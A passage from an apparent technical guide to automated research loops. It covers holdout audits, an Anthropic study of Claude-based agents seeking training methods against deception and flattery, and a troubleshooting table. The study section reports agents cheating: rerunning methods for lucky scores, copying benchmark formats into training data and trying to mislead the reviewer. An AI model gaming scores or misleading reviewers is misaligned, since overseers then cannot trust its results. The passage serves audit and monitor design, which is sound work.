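For autoresearch, the holdout can be a file of text that the agent has never used for training or scoring. Before opening it, the auditor should write down the final version's commit ID, the number of runs and the gain that will count as success. If the auditor does five new runs each of the original and the final version and requires a gain of 1.04 standard deviations of seed noise, a final version that is no better than the original has a 5% chance of passing. This threshold needs no correction for the night's 100 trials, because only one comparison uses the new text. If the final version fails, the auditor can resume the search, but the next audit needs new text, which is easy to find.

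### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most thorough checks of this kind come from a loop that improves the safety of language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents proposed training methods and trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt, trying to raise its score on three to five safety benchmarks.

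The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which makes it harder to win by exploiting one benchmark. For example, a method that closed half the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the other would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it one third.

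Each of the ten behaviours had a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. When agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to the unseen ones. This is a warning for autoresearch, which relies on a single score.

The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Because this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice, they relied on another test, Petri, in which an AI auditor holds conversations with the model and invents new situations. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

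The evaluator rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, it could not detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods passed, although each made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A builder should calculate the smallest loss a check like this can detect before relying on it.

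A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In a few others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark into its training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Rerunning was the only form of cheating that reached the top three on a leaderboard. A controller could remove the incentive to rerun by averaging all runs of identical code. The true rate of cheating may be higher, since the same model powered the agents and confirmed each case.

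### Symptoms and checks

Some problems are easier to recognise from their effect on the log than from the code. The table lists what to look at first:

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One gain is much larger than all the others | The model sees the answers, or the evaluator has changed | Compare the evaluator's hash, then read the diff |
| Gains disappear with new seeds | Seed noise, or a margin that is too small | Measure the noise again and rerun each kept change |
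| The loop keeps nothing for 20 trials or more | The incumbent had a lucky score, the file that ran isn't the committed one, or the agent is stuck | Rerun the incumbent, compare file hashes, then read the agent's recent ideas |
| Every trial fails from some point on | A full disk, a changed package, or an evaluator that runs out of time | Run the unedited program in a fresh container |
| Two different edits get exactly the same score | An old log, or an edit that never took effect | Check the trial number and the hash of the file that ran |
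| The loop keeps worse candidates and reverts better ones | A reversed score, or an incumbent score of `nan` or a cut-off number | Score two models whose order is known, then check the incumbent's recorded score |
| Trials take longer, although the training limit hasn't changed | Work outside the timed phase, or processes left over from earlier trials | Compare total times and list the running processes |
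| A kept version no longer reproduces its score | A lucky run, different packages, or a file that git didn't save | Rebuild the container and run the version with several seeds |
| The score improves on the validation set but not on the holdout | Memorised answers, or too much reuse of the validation set | Look for special cases and long lists of constants |
| The score improves, but users find the result worse | The score leaves out something that matters | Add other measures and have a person inspect examples |
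| The log has fewer trials than the controller started | A git reset removed rows, or the loop crashed | Compare the log with the copy on another machine |
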